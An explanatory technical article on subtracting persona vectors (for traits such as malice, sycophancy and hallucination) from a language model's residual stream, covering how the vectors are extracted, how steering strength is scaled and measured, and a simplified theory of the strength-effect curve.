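# Subtracting a persona vector from a language model's activations and choosing how much to subtract

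## The operation and the quantities used to judge it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. A persona vector is a list of numbers marking the direction in which the activations shift when the model's output displays a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to invent facts. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Further training can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names persona steering as a possible way to undo these changes.

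The hard part is deciding how much to subtract. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), steering too weakly leaves the behaviour unchanged, while steering too strongly ruins the model's performance.

### Where the vector acts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers). It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model common in steering research, has 28. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

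Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the part known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received and leave the rest of it in place. If h is the vector entering a layer, then, omitting a rescaling step:

m = h + attention(h)

h_next = m + MLP(m)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any point it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It may hold a few hundred numbers per token position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

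This additive structure makes steering easy, because a researcher can add or subtract a vector at any layer the same way the layer itself does. Information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues note, so a single edit at layer 20 reaches every layer after it. Attention then carries the effects to later tokens.

Many researchers suppose that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving along one direction makes a concept more or less present. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis. Steering relies on it being at least roughly true of the trait, because otherwise there would be no useful vector to subtract.

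### Extracting a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced the automated procedure for extracting persona vectors in 2025. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) restates it and applies it to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The procedure starts from the name of a trait and a short plain-language description.

1. A strong language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other calls for its absence.
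2. The model under study answers 20 questions, chosen to bring the trait out, under each of the ten prompts. This gives 200 responses, half of them from each side.
3. For every response, the researcher records the residual stream at a given layer and averages it over all the tokens of the response. Each response is now a single vector.
4. The researcher averages the vectors from the trait-inducing side, averages those from the other side, and subtracts the second mean from the first.

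The result is the persona vector for that layer:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The procedure yields one such vector per layer, and the researcher then has to choose where to use it.

The prompts call for the trait or its opposite directly. For the evil trait, one reads "Use deception and cruelty as tools in your responses", and its partner begins "Be honest and kind in your responses". In another pair, one prompt calls for satisfaction at human suffering and the other for compassion for humanity. For sycophancy, one prompt calls for praise and agreement so that users feel validated in their views, while its partner calls for balanced answers that may include respectful disagreement.

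Izawa and colleagues call the second prompt in each pair "neutral", which is a little misleading because these prompts instruct the model to be kind (for evil) or not to flatter (for sycophancy). The vector therefore runs from a model told to behave well to a model told to behave badly, and a model given no instructions may lie somewhere in between.

Subtracting the means works because both sets of responses answer the same questions, so what they share, such as the language and much of the subject matter, largely cancels out. Any consistent difference between them remains, and that may include more than the trait. If the cruel answers were also shorter or more dramatic than the kind ones, the vector would include some of that difference too.

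Some researchers filter the response pairs before averaging. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studies altruism and other strategic traits in Qwen2.5-7B, has a second language model rate every response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and keeps a pair only if the response meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50. This removes cases where the model ignored its system prompt.

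The method has also worked with some other parts changed. *Persona Matters* (2026) applies it to seven traits relevant to education, again with five instruction variants and 20 questions. Its code can average over the prompt tokens or take only the last prompt token, but the reported experiments use the average over response tokens. *PERSONA* (2026) varies the model that writes the contrasting prompts while steering the same target, Llama-3-8B, and reports that the vectors remain effective even when the prompts come from a compact open-source model. The procedure therefore does not seem to depend on one particular prompt writer, though this was tested on only one target model.

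### The subtraction

To suppress a trait, the researcher subtracts a multiple of its vector from the residual stream at the chosen layer, at every token of the response:

h' = h − c·v

The operation is h' = h − cv, where h is the activation the model computed, h' is the activation passed to the next layer, v is the persona vector, and c is the coefficient. Most papers write the same operation as h + αv and suppress the trait with a negative α, so c = −α.

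A small example shows what happens. Suppose that the residual stream held only two numbers per token. The mean activation with the trait is (5, 6) and the mean without it is (2, 2), so v = (3, 4), which has a length of 5. While writing a reply, the model reaches the activation h = (6, 5). Subtracting with c = 1 gives

h' = (6, 5) − 1 × (3, 4) = (3, 1)

and with c = 0.5 it gives (4.5, 3).

The component of the activation along v measures how far the activation extends in the direction of the trait. We compute it by dividing v by its length, which gives (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the result entry by entry with the activation, and adding the products. For (6, 5), the component is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6. Subtracting v with c = 1 reduces it by 5, to 2.6, and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged.

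Another token, with activation (2, 1), has a component of only 2 along v, so it carries much less of the trait. The same subtraction moves it to (−1, −3), where its component is −3. The table compares this subtraction with two other ways of editing the stream.

| Activation | Component along v before | After subtraction, c = 1 | After projection | After clamping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | 7.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 1 |
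| (2, 1) | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 1 |

Projection removes an activation's component along the persona vector v, and clamping sets that component to a fixed value, so the size of either edit depends on the activation. Subtraction removes the same amount regardless of how much of the trait is present, so it can push the component well below zero on tokens that carried little of the trait.

All of these edits are in current use. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) erases a component completely or replaces it with the value observed in a comparison run, and neither edit has a strength to tune. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a study of sycophancy, compares fixed subtraction with a version that scales with the component. In the scaled version, a coefficient of 1 removes the component exactly, a smaller one removes a fraction of it, and a larger one reverses its sign. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a one-sided clamp,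 which raises the component along a desirable direction to a minimum value only if it is below that value. Fixed subtraction is the simplest to implement because it doesn't require measuring the activation first, but its results depend on choosing c well.

### How the method developed

Lambert traces the idea of doing arithmetic with concepts to word2vec, a system that predates today's language models and represents words as vectors. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

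Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied this arithmetic to the activations of a running language model. Their method, activation addition, needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run the model on both prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiply the difference by an "injection coefficient", and add the result while the model processes a new prompt. When they added the love vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection.

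Steering reduced toxicity but also made the text less fluent. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, it lowered the average toxicity of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were smaller for Llama 3, where toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, cited in later work as Rimsky) objected that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours and was sensitive to the choice of prompts. They used hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and the other with the letter that opposes it. They recorded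 the activations at the answer letter, averaged the differences within each pair across all pairs, and added or subtracted the result at every position after the user's prompt.

In one example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user thinks people should eat only dessert at every meal. When the sycophancy vector is added with a multiplier of 2, Llama 2 7B generates a reply that this is a great idea. When the vector is subtracted with the same multiplier, the reply does not recommend the diet and mentions sugar and fat. On multiple-choice tests of the 13B model, subtraction with a multiplier of 1 lowered the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.42 and that of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56. Adding the sycophancy vector also lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, to 0.60, so a vector can evidently work better in one direction than in the other.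 Panickssery and colleagues also found that larger multipliers degraded the quality of open-ended text, so they limited the range.

The persona pipeline of 2025 kept the difference of means and automated the other steps. It generates the prompts from a description of the trait, so the researcher no longer has to collect a dataset of questions and answers for each behaviour. It also takes activations from whole free-form responses, while contrastive activation addition used a single answer letter. Whole responses seem to suit the intended use better, since a trait like malice appears over several sentences. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) places both methods in the same difference-based family. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) still uses contrastive activation addition for comparison, with negative multipliers to reduce sycophancy.

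### What researchers measure

Researchers test a subtraction by checking whether the trait decreased and whether the model still works. They use one main measure for the trait and several for whether the model still works, which do not always give the same result.

The trait score is a rating from 0 to 100 of how strongly a response shows the trait. A second language model, the judge, assigns it based on a description of the trait, the question and the response. Izawa and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and follow the scoring method of the 2025 pipeline. They weight each possible number by the probability the judge gives it, which allows finer differences than taking the single whole number the judge prints.

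The evaluation uses 20 questions that were not used to build the vector, again under all ten system prompts. The suppression tests subtract the vector while a system prompt still instructs the model to show the trait, so a low score means that the subtraction overcame an explicit instruction. It does not show that the same coefficient would remove a trait that training had built into the model.

The coherence score, also from 0 to 100, comes from the same judge with a different rubric. A score of 0 means that the text is not valid English, 50 means that it makes some sense but rambles, and 100 means that the response shows a clear grasp of the question with no sign of confusion. The judge is supposed to ignore whether the answer is correct, so a cruel or false answer can still score 100. However, a score of 100 also requires the absence of hallucinations, so the coherence score is probably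 not independent of the trait score when the trait is hallucination.

Izawa and colleagues tested the language model judge by giving three people 60 pairs of responses for each measure and asking which response in each pair showed more of the trait or was more coherent. The human choices agreed with the judge's scores 92.8% of the time for the trait and 91.7% for coherence. The test was easy, because each pair set a response scoring above 80 against one scoring between 10 and 30. The results support using the judge to tell working text from broken text, but they provide little evidence about whether a reader would notice a fall from 90 to 80.

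The remaining measures do not use a judge's rating of the text. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests whether the model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly in 57 subjects across science, technology, the humanities and the social sciences. Because the test requires no extended writing, a model could in principle keep its MMLU score while producing muddled paragraphs.

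Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Izawa and colleagues let the steered model write a response, then feed that response back into the original model without steering and see how probable it finds each token. For a response of N tokens, the usual formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the unsteered model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values generally indicate more natural text, although a response that repeats one phrase over and over is also easy to predict. Turner and colleagues also reversed the test, measuring how well the steered model predicted text from the web, and in their sentiment experiments they measured fluency with a separate GPT-3 model. Figures from such different set-ups are not directly comparable.

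IFEval (Instruction-Following Evaluation) tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required format. Unlike MMLU, it requires the model to write text, but a response can meet a word count and still make little sense.

A dose-response curve plots any of these scores against c. Collapse is the range of coefficients in which the output turns repetitive, garbled or unrelated to the prompt. A fall in the trait score does not by itself show that the persona vector is responsible, because a large enough push in any direction might disrupt the trait along with everything else. To help rule this out, the researcher can run a matched-dose random control, which means subtracting a random vector of the same size and checking whether the trait score falls just as far.

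## What the coefficient measures

A coefficient of 2 means subtracting twice the persona vector from the activation. The size of that change depends on the vector's norm, and its effect depends on the activation's norm and on how many tokens the subtraction is applied to. Two researchers can therefore both report c = 2 for interventions that differ in strength by a factor of ten.

### Three scales for the same push

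The length of a vector, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. On the raw scale, the researcher subtracts c times the vector as the extraction procedure produced it, so the subtracted vector has length c × ‖v‖. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes the raw scale as the convention in steering research.

On the unit-normalised scale, the researcher first divides the vector by its own length, and the coefficient alone then sets the length of the push. The relative dose is the length of the push divided by the length of the activation that receives it. Converting between the scales takes two lengths:

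unit coefficient = raw coefficient × ‖v‖

relative dose = unit coefficient / ‖h‖

If the vector has a length of 8 and the activation has a length of 80, a raw coefficient of 2 is 16 on the unit scale and a relative dose of 0.2. In the table, the raw coefficient stays at 2 while the two lengths change. All the numbers are invented.

| Vector length | Activation length | Raw coefficient | Unit coefficient | Relative dose |
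|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 2 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 80 | 2 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 160 | 2 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 160 | 2 | 8 | 0.05 |

The relative dose comes closest to describing what later layers receive. In most current models, the attention and MLP parts rescale their input to a standard length before processing it. Subtracting a vector of length 16 therefore has a much larger effect on an activation of length 80 (a relative dose of 0.2) than on one of length 800 (0.02). A relative dose of 0.2 can change the activation's direction by at most about 12 degrees, and a dose of 0.7 by at most about 44.

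The length of a raw persona vector depends on how the researcher extracted it. Prompts that call for extreme cruelty should give a longer vector than prompts that call for mild unkindness, and discarding responses that barely show the trait should lengthen it further. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and notes that raw lengths vary across behaviours and layers. Raj's remedy is to rescale all seven vectors at a layer to their average length, so that a coefficient of 1 gives the same push for sycophancy as for refusal. This still does not make coefficients comparable between layers or between models, because the activations differ in length too. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength,

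η = |α| × m / r

where α is the coefficient, m is the average vector length at the layer, and r is the average length of the activations there without steering. This is the relative dose under another name.

Wu and colleagues built vectors for concepts such as Paris in Qwen3 models of several sizes and divided the length of each model's raw vector by the length of its activations. The ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 and had no clear relation to model size, so a raw coefficient of 1 made a change more than twice as large, relative to the activations, in some models as in others.

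This variation helped produce a false finding that larger models are easier to steer. The trend appeared with raw coefficients, a fixed layer and a simple measure of the target word's probability, but it disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected any one of those three choices.

### The activation's length

Activations tend to grow longer with depth, because each layer adds its output to the running total. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) found that the length rose exponentially with depth in every model it tested, and that the pattern differed even between models of the same family.

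*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations in Gemma-2-2B have a length of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. A push of length 16 would be a relative dose of 0.21 at layer 22 and 0.09 at layer 24. Moving a unit vector from layer 22 to layer 24 without changing the coefficient therefore more than halves the relative dose.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this arithmetic. Its experiments on Gemma 2 2B used the same coefficients at every layer. Large coefficients lowered MMLU accuracy in the early layers, where activation vectors are short, and later layers generally did better.

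Khan and colleagues steered with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many simpler features, and found that the model's output collapsed at layer 24. They attribute this to the longer activations there, which they say made the same coefficients apply about 2.5 times more force. That would be true only if the coefficient were multiplied by the activation length, and their printed formula has no such factor. Relative to activation length, the dose was the same at both layers if they used that factor and smaller at layer 24 if they didn't, so layer 24 was probably more fragile for some other reason.

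Researchers who use the relative scale must also choose which activation length to use. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the average length at the last prompt token, although it steers only response tokens. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of each token's own activation.

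The two versions can differ noticeably on individual tokens. Suppose the average activation length is 80 and the coefficient is 0.2. With the average, the subtracted vector has length 16 at every token, which is 0.27 of the length of an activation of length 60 and 0.13 of one of length 120. With each token's own length, the subtracted vectors have lengths 12 and 24, which is 0.2 of the activation's length in both cases.

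### Published coefficients side by side

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the relative scale because activation lengths change considerably during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from raw text. They extracted persona vectors at many points in pretraining from two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, and needed a given coefficient to mean the same thing at each point.

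*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used unit vectors to reduce sycophancy in two larger models. Some of the vectors represent roles such as Skeptic or Judge, and one is a sycophancy vector made by contrastive activation addition. The table gives the absolute values of the coefficients.

| Source | Model and layer | Scale | Coefficient | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
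| Kelkar and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 of 46 | Unit | 2,000 | All |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, layer 32 of 64 | Unit | 200 | All |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B, layers 16 and 20 | Relative | 0.3 to 0.5 | Response |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, layer 16 | Relative | 0.55 | Response |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Apertus-8B, layers 16 and 20 | Relative | 0.15 to 0.5 | Response |
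| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Apertus-8B-Instruct, layers 16 and 20 | Relative | 0.3 to 0.7 | Response |

The OLMo and Apertus doses are comparable because they share a scale and a procedure, but equal doses can have different effects. Apertus stayed coherent at a dose of 0.5 of the evil vector late in pretraining but not early on, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.2 for the earlier stages. All of these doses were for adding the vector to bring out the trait. They show roughly how large a change in activations these models can tolerate, but are weaker evidence about how much to subtract.

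The values of 2,000 and 200 are on the same unit scale, so the push on Gemma was ten times as long as the push on Qwen. It is unknown whether it was also a larger dose relative to the activations, because Kelkar and colleagues do not give the activation lengths. They attribute the gap to Qwen's shorter activations, and they list as a limitation that they set both ranges by hand after watching where the output degraded. If Gemma's activations had a length of 10,000 at that layer, a coefficient of 2,000 would be a relative dose of 0.2. At a length of 4,000, it would be 0.5. Without the actual lengths, nobody can place the Gemma and Qwen values on the same scale as the OLMo and Apertus ones.

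One control run used a coefficient from one model on another without converting it. It steered Qwen with a random vector at 2,000, a default left over from the Gemma configuration, and Qwen gave repetitive non-answers to all 16 factual claims in the test.

### What a coefficient of 1 does

The raw scale has one advantage over the others, which is that a coefficient of 1 has a definite meaning. Write μ₊ for the mean activation with the trait and μ₋ for the mean without it, so that v = μ₊ − μ₋. Subtracting v once from the trait-showing mean gives

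μ₊ − v = μ₋

A coefficient of 1 carries the average trait-showing state exactly to the average neutral state ("neutral" here means the side of the extraction prompts that calls for the trait's absence). Subtracting v once from the neutral mean gives

μ₋ − v = μ₋ − (μ₊ − μ₋)

Subtracting v from the neutral mean gives a point that is as far from the neutral mean as the trait-showing mean is, but in the opposite direction. In the two-number example from the previous section, the trait-showing mean was (5, 6), the neutral mean was (2, 2), and v was (3, 4). Subtracting v takes (5, 6) to (2, 2), and it takes (2, 2) to (−1, −2).

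The same reasoning applies to activations between the two means. Let t be an activation's position along the line between them, with t = 0 at the neutral mean and t = 1 at the trait-showing mean. Subtracting c·v moves the activation from t to t − c, so the coefficient that brings it to neutral is c = t, which differs from prompt to prompt.

A constant coefficient large enough for the worst prompts will therefore overshoot on ordinary ones, which are far more common in most uses. When the system prompt is an instruction to be cruel, t is near 1, and c = 1 brings the activation to about 0. When a user asks for a pasta recipe, t may be 0.2, and the same subtraction takes the activation to −0.8. Halving the coefficient leaves the cruel case at about 0.5 and still takes the recipe to −0.3.

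Overshoot can also build up within one response. The subtraction makes the first sentences less cruel, and those sentences become part of the model's context. Later tokens then probably start from a lower t, but the subtraction still lowers it by the same amount.

The extraction procedure collects no responses below t = 0, so a model's behavior there is hard to predict. For sycophancy, the obvious worry is that the model will disagree with everything, including true statements. Kelkar and colleagues used their 16 factual claims to check for this.

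Reaching the neutral mean at one layer does not guarantee neutral behaviour. If the researcher steers only the response, the tokens of the cruel system prompt keep their original activations, which can still affect the response through attention in later layers. This is a reason to raise c above 1 when an instruction counteracts the subtraction.

The doses in the table may lie well beyond it. If persona vectors had the same length relative to activations as the concept vectors of Wu and colleagues, a relative dose of 0.5 would correspond to a raw coefficient of roughly 2 to 4. This is only a rough guide, since the vectors and models were different.

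### How many tokens receive the push

A coefficient sets the size of the change to the activations at a single token, and researchers differ in which tokens they steer. Kelkar and colleagues steer all of them, including the prompt, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues steer only the response. Others steer the last token of the prompt, or that token and the few after it.

The simplest way to compare these choices is to add up the pushes across tokens. If the push is 16 per token, the prompt has 40 tokens and the response has 100, then steering only the last prompt token gives a total of 16. Steering five tokens gives 80, steering the whole response gives 1,600, and steering both the prompt and the response gives 2,240.

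These totals exaggerate the differences because attention averages information across tokens instead of adding it up. When the model processes a token, each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that sum to 1. If steered tokens have 30% of the weight, the average shifts by about 30% of what it would if every token were steered. Steering more tokens can raise that share to at most 100%. In the layers above the edit, a token in a steered response is therefore affected both by the subtraction at its own position and by attention to earlier steered tokens.

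The choice of which tokens to steer affects how the dose changes over the response. If the researcher steers both the prompt and the response, the steered share of the context is at its maximum from the start. If the researcher steers only the response, the first generated tokens attend mostly to an unsteered prompt, and the steered share rises as the response grows, so a coefficient that works for short responses may be too large for long ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues capped most of their test responses at 64 tokens, while Xenos and colleagues allowed up to 300.

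Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out how strong a push at a single token must be to replace weaker pushes at many. If λ is the strength at each of the many positions, the matching strength at one position is

β = λ × (attention weight on all the steered positions) / (attention weight on the one position)

If the steered positions together receive 60% of the attention and the last prompt token receives 5%, a strength of 0.1 at every steered position matches a strength of 1.2 at the last prompt token alone.

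The formula assumes that the push leaves the attention weights unchanged. This is only approximately true, because changing an activation also changes how much attention it receives. Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on OLMo 3 7B, with 128 positions steered at a strength of 0.1. Of the single-token strengths they tried, the predicted one came closest on average to reproducing the attention output of full steering.

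Zhu and Zhu point out that matching attention output is not the same as matching behaviour, because repeated pushes also change everything the model computes afterwards. Still, in their behavioural tests, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and did less damage to general ability. The effect of a short push can last because the first words it produces stay in the context. In one example, steering only the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse the request without further steering.

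### The sign of the coefficient

Persona vectors point toward the trait to be suppressed, but some steering vectors point away from it. Kelkar and colleagues compute a role vector by taking the model's average activation while playing a role and subtracting its average activation as the ordinary assistant. They add the Skeptic vector to make the model more like a sceptic. On the same models, they subtract the sycophancy vector, which points toward the unwanted behaviour. To interpret a coefficient's sign, the reader therefore needs to know which average was subtracted from which.

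Knowing how a persona vector is defined does not always tell you whether to add or subtract it. Kelkar and colleagues expected that adding the vector for any critical role would reduce sycophancy, and for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate it did so on both Gemma and Qwen. Adding either the Scientist or the Contrarian vector with a coefficient of 2,000 also reduced sycophancy on Gemma. On Qwen, however, sycophancy fell when they subtracted either vector, with a coefficient of 100 for Scientist and 200 for Contrarian. All four of these reductions were statistically significant in each of three repeated tests, so chance variation between test questions is unlikely to explain them.

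How far the role vectors point away from the sycophancy vector doesn't explain the reversal, since they are nearly at right angles to it on both models. Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate lean very slightly toward sycophancy on Gemma and very slightly away from it on Qwen, yet adding them reduced sycophancy on both. Kelkar and colleagues say that angles so close to 90 degrees cannot account for the signs.

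A better explanation, at least for Qwen, may be that almost any change of this size to the activations reduces sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues measured sycophancy as the gap between the log-probabilities of the agreeing answer and the honest one. On Qwen, ten random vectors of length 200 narrowed this gap by 0.76 on average when added and by 1.10 when subtracted. Subtracting Contrarian narrowed it by 2.27, only about 1.4 standard deviations beyond the random average. Tuning could select either sign, so if both lower the score, the selected sign may have little to do with the role.

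Similarly, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that on OLMo-3, random vectors and vectors built from the real data with shuffled labels lowered the sycophancy score in eight of ten comparisons when applied at the same dose as the real vector.

The sign of a persona vector is more reliable, because the extraction procedure builds the vector from the trait itself. It still needs checking, since Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy in one model even when they added it. One can check the sign by adding and subtracting the vector at the same dose and comparing the results with those of a random vector at that dose.

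## What theory predicts about steering strength

Coefficients transfer poorly between models, so researchers usually have to find a good one by trial. A theory could at least predict the shape of the curve relating the coefficient to its effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues developed one for steering vectors built as a difference of means, which include persona vectors. They proved most of their results for a model much simpler than a transformer, then checked whether real models follow the same patterns. The formulas below subtract the vector where theirs add it, so a negative c means adding the vector.

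### The simplified model

The simplified model stores one vector h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model has no attention, no layers after the edit and no rescaling of activations. Training can set each context's vector freely, because large language models are assumed to be flexible enough to fit almost any training data.

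The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that each concept is a set of tokens and no token belongs to two concepts. It also supposes that each context contains tokens from a single concept, and that a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The second is perfect training, meaning the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the first assumption is unrealistic, because real contexts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words.

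Their example uses a vocabulary of nine letters in three concepts: lowercase (a, b, c), uppercase (A, B, C) and Greek (α, β, γ). Suppose each letter has a 0.3 probability of coming next after a context from its own concept, such as "aab" for lowercase, and a 1/60 probability after any other context.

The central quantity is the log-odds of a token z:

M(z) = (average of log p(z) over trait contexts) − (average of log p(z) over comparison contexts)

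A token with M = 1 is about 2.7 times as likely in trait contexts as in comparison contexts. If lowercase is the trait and uppercase is the comparison, each lowercase letter has M = log 18, or about 2.89. Each uppercase letter has M of about −2.89, and the Greek letters have M = 0 because they are equally rare in both contexts.

Subtracting c·v from h changes the scores by c times W·v. For each token, the matching entry of W·v equals M(z) plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, and the softmax cancels that constant. The steered probability is therefore

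p_c(z) = p(z) × e^(−c·M(z)) / Σ p(z′) × e^(−c·M(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. The other results for the simplified model follow from this formula.

### Most tokens rise and then fall

Applying the formula after the context "aab" gives these total probabilities for the three kinds of letter.

| c | Lowercase (the trait) | Uppercase | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
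| 0.25 | 0.741 | 0.175 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.105 |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.741 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

At c = 1, the model treats the lowercase context exactly as it would an uppercase one. This matches the earlier result that c = 1 moves the trait-showing average to the neutral average. At c = 2, the model writes almost entirely in capitals.

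The probability of the Greek letters doubles by c = 0.5 and then falls, although they are unrelated to the contrast between lowercase and uppercase. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow such a "bump". As c grows, a token gains probability while its M is below the average M of the model's current predictions, and loses probability when its M is above it. Subtraction moves probability towards tokens with low M, so the average keeps falling. Each token therefore rises until the average reaches its own M, and then falls. The only exceptions are the tokens with the lowest M, which keep rising, and those with the highest M, which keep falling.

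A token's probability can peak at a negative c, and then any subtraction lowers it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that this holds for trait tokens in contexts that don't express the trait, if tokens are rare enough outside their own concept's contexts. In contexts that do express the trait, the average M starts high, so words weakly associated with the trait can become more likely at first. In a cruel passage, a small subtraction might make "murderous" less likely and "cold" more likely, which would soften the cruelty before removing it.

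The peak's location also depends on the context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt.

### The trait follows an S-shaped curve

Adding up the probabilities of all the trait's tokens gives the probability P of the trait as a whole. The natural scale for it is log(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of the trait, which is 0 when P is one half. As c increases, these log-odds fall at a rate equal to

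(average M of the trait's tokens) − (average M of all other tokens)

with both averages weighted by the current probabilities. The gap is always positive, so P always falls as c increases. If the gap were constant, P would follow the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, which is flat near 1, steep around one half and flat again near 0. In the letter example the gap is nearly constant, and each step of 0.25 in c lowers the log-odds by between 1.1 and 1.4.

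The prediction is less precise than it sounds because the gap can change with c and stretch the curve. The theory guarantees only that the curve keeps falling and that its rate of fall never exceeds a maximum, which depends on the difference between the highest and lowest M.

A concept other than the trait disappears at large doses in both directions, as the Greek letters do, if it contains neither the tokens with the highest M nor those with the lowest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe such concepts as returning to their unsteered probability, but their formula sends the probability to zero. An earlier analysis by Park and colleagues assumed that different concepts have directions at right angles to each other, and predicted that concepts other than the target would keep their probability. In practice, whether a concept keeps its probability probably depends on how entangled it is with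 the trait.

The S-shape had already appeared in experiments. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered models towards concepts such as truthfulness, humour and creativity. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite their finding that the presence of a concept followed this curve.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reached the same curve by a different route. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief that it should act out a persona. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the persona, and steering changes the belief that the model starts with. In the notation used here, their equation is

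log-odds of the persona = b − a·c + g·N^k

where N is the number of examples in the prompt and a, b, g and k are constants fitted to the model's behaviour.

They tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They fitted the equation's constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

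The equation implies that, to keep the trait unlikely, the coefficient must be larger when the prompt contains more examples of the trait. With a fixed coefficient, enough examples will overcome the subtraction, and Bigelow and colleagues could predict how many that would take.

The S-curve held only between strengths of −3 and 3 for the three personas named above, and only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two personas based on moral nihilism. Beyond some strength, the behaviour no longer changed steadily in one direction. Steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

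### What a small dose costs

Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower value again means that the model predicts the text better. For a single context, subtracting c·v raises the cross-entropy by

log( Σ p(z) × e^(−c·M(z)) ) + c × E[M]

where E[M] is the average of M under the unsteered probabilities. For small c this is close to

½ × Var(M) × c²

where Var(M) is the variance of M, a measure of how widely it varies among the tokens likely to come next. For a whole dataset, Taimeskhanov and colleagues average the variance over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs.

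As an example, take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and log-odds M of 1, 0 and −1. The average of M is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and its variance is 0.7 − 0.09 = 0.61, so the estimate is 0.305 × c². At c = 1, the sum in the exact formula is

0.5 × 0.368 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 1.028

Its logarithm is 0.027, and adding 0.3 gives an increase of 0.327.

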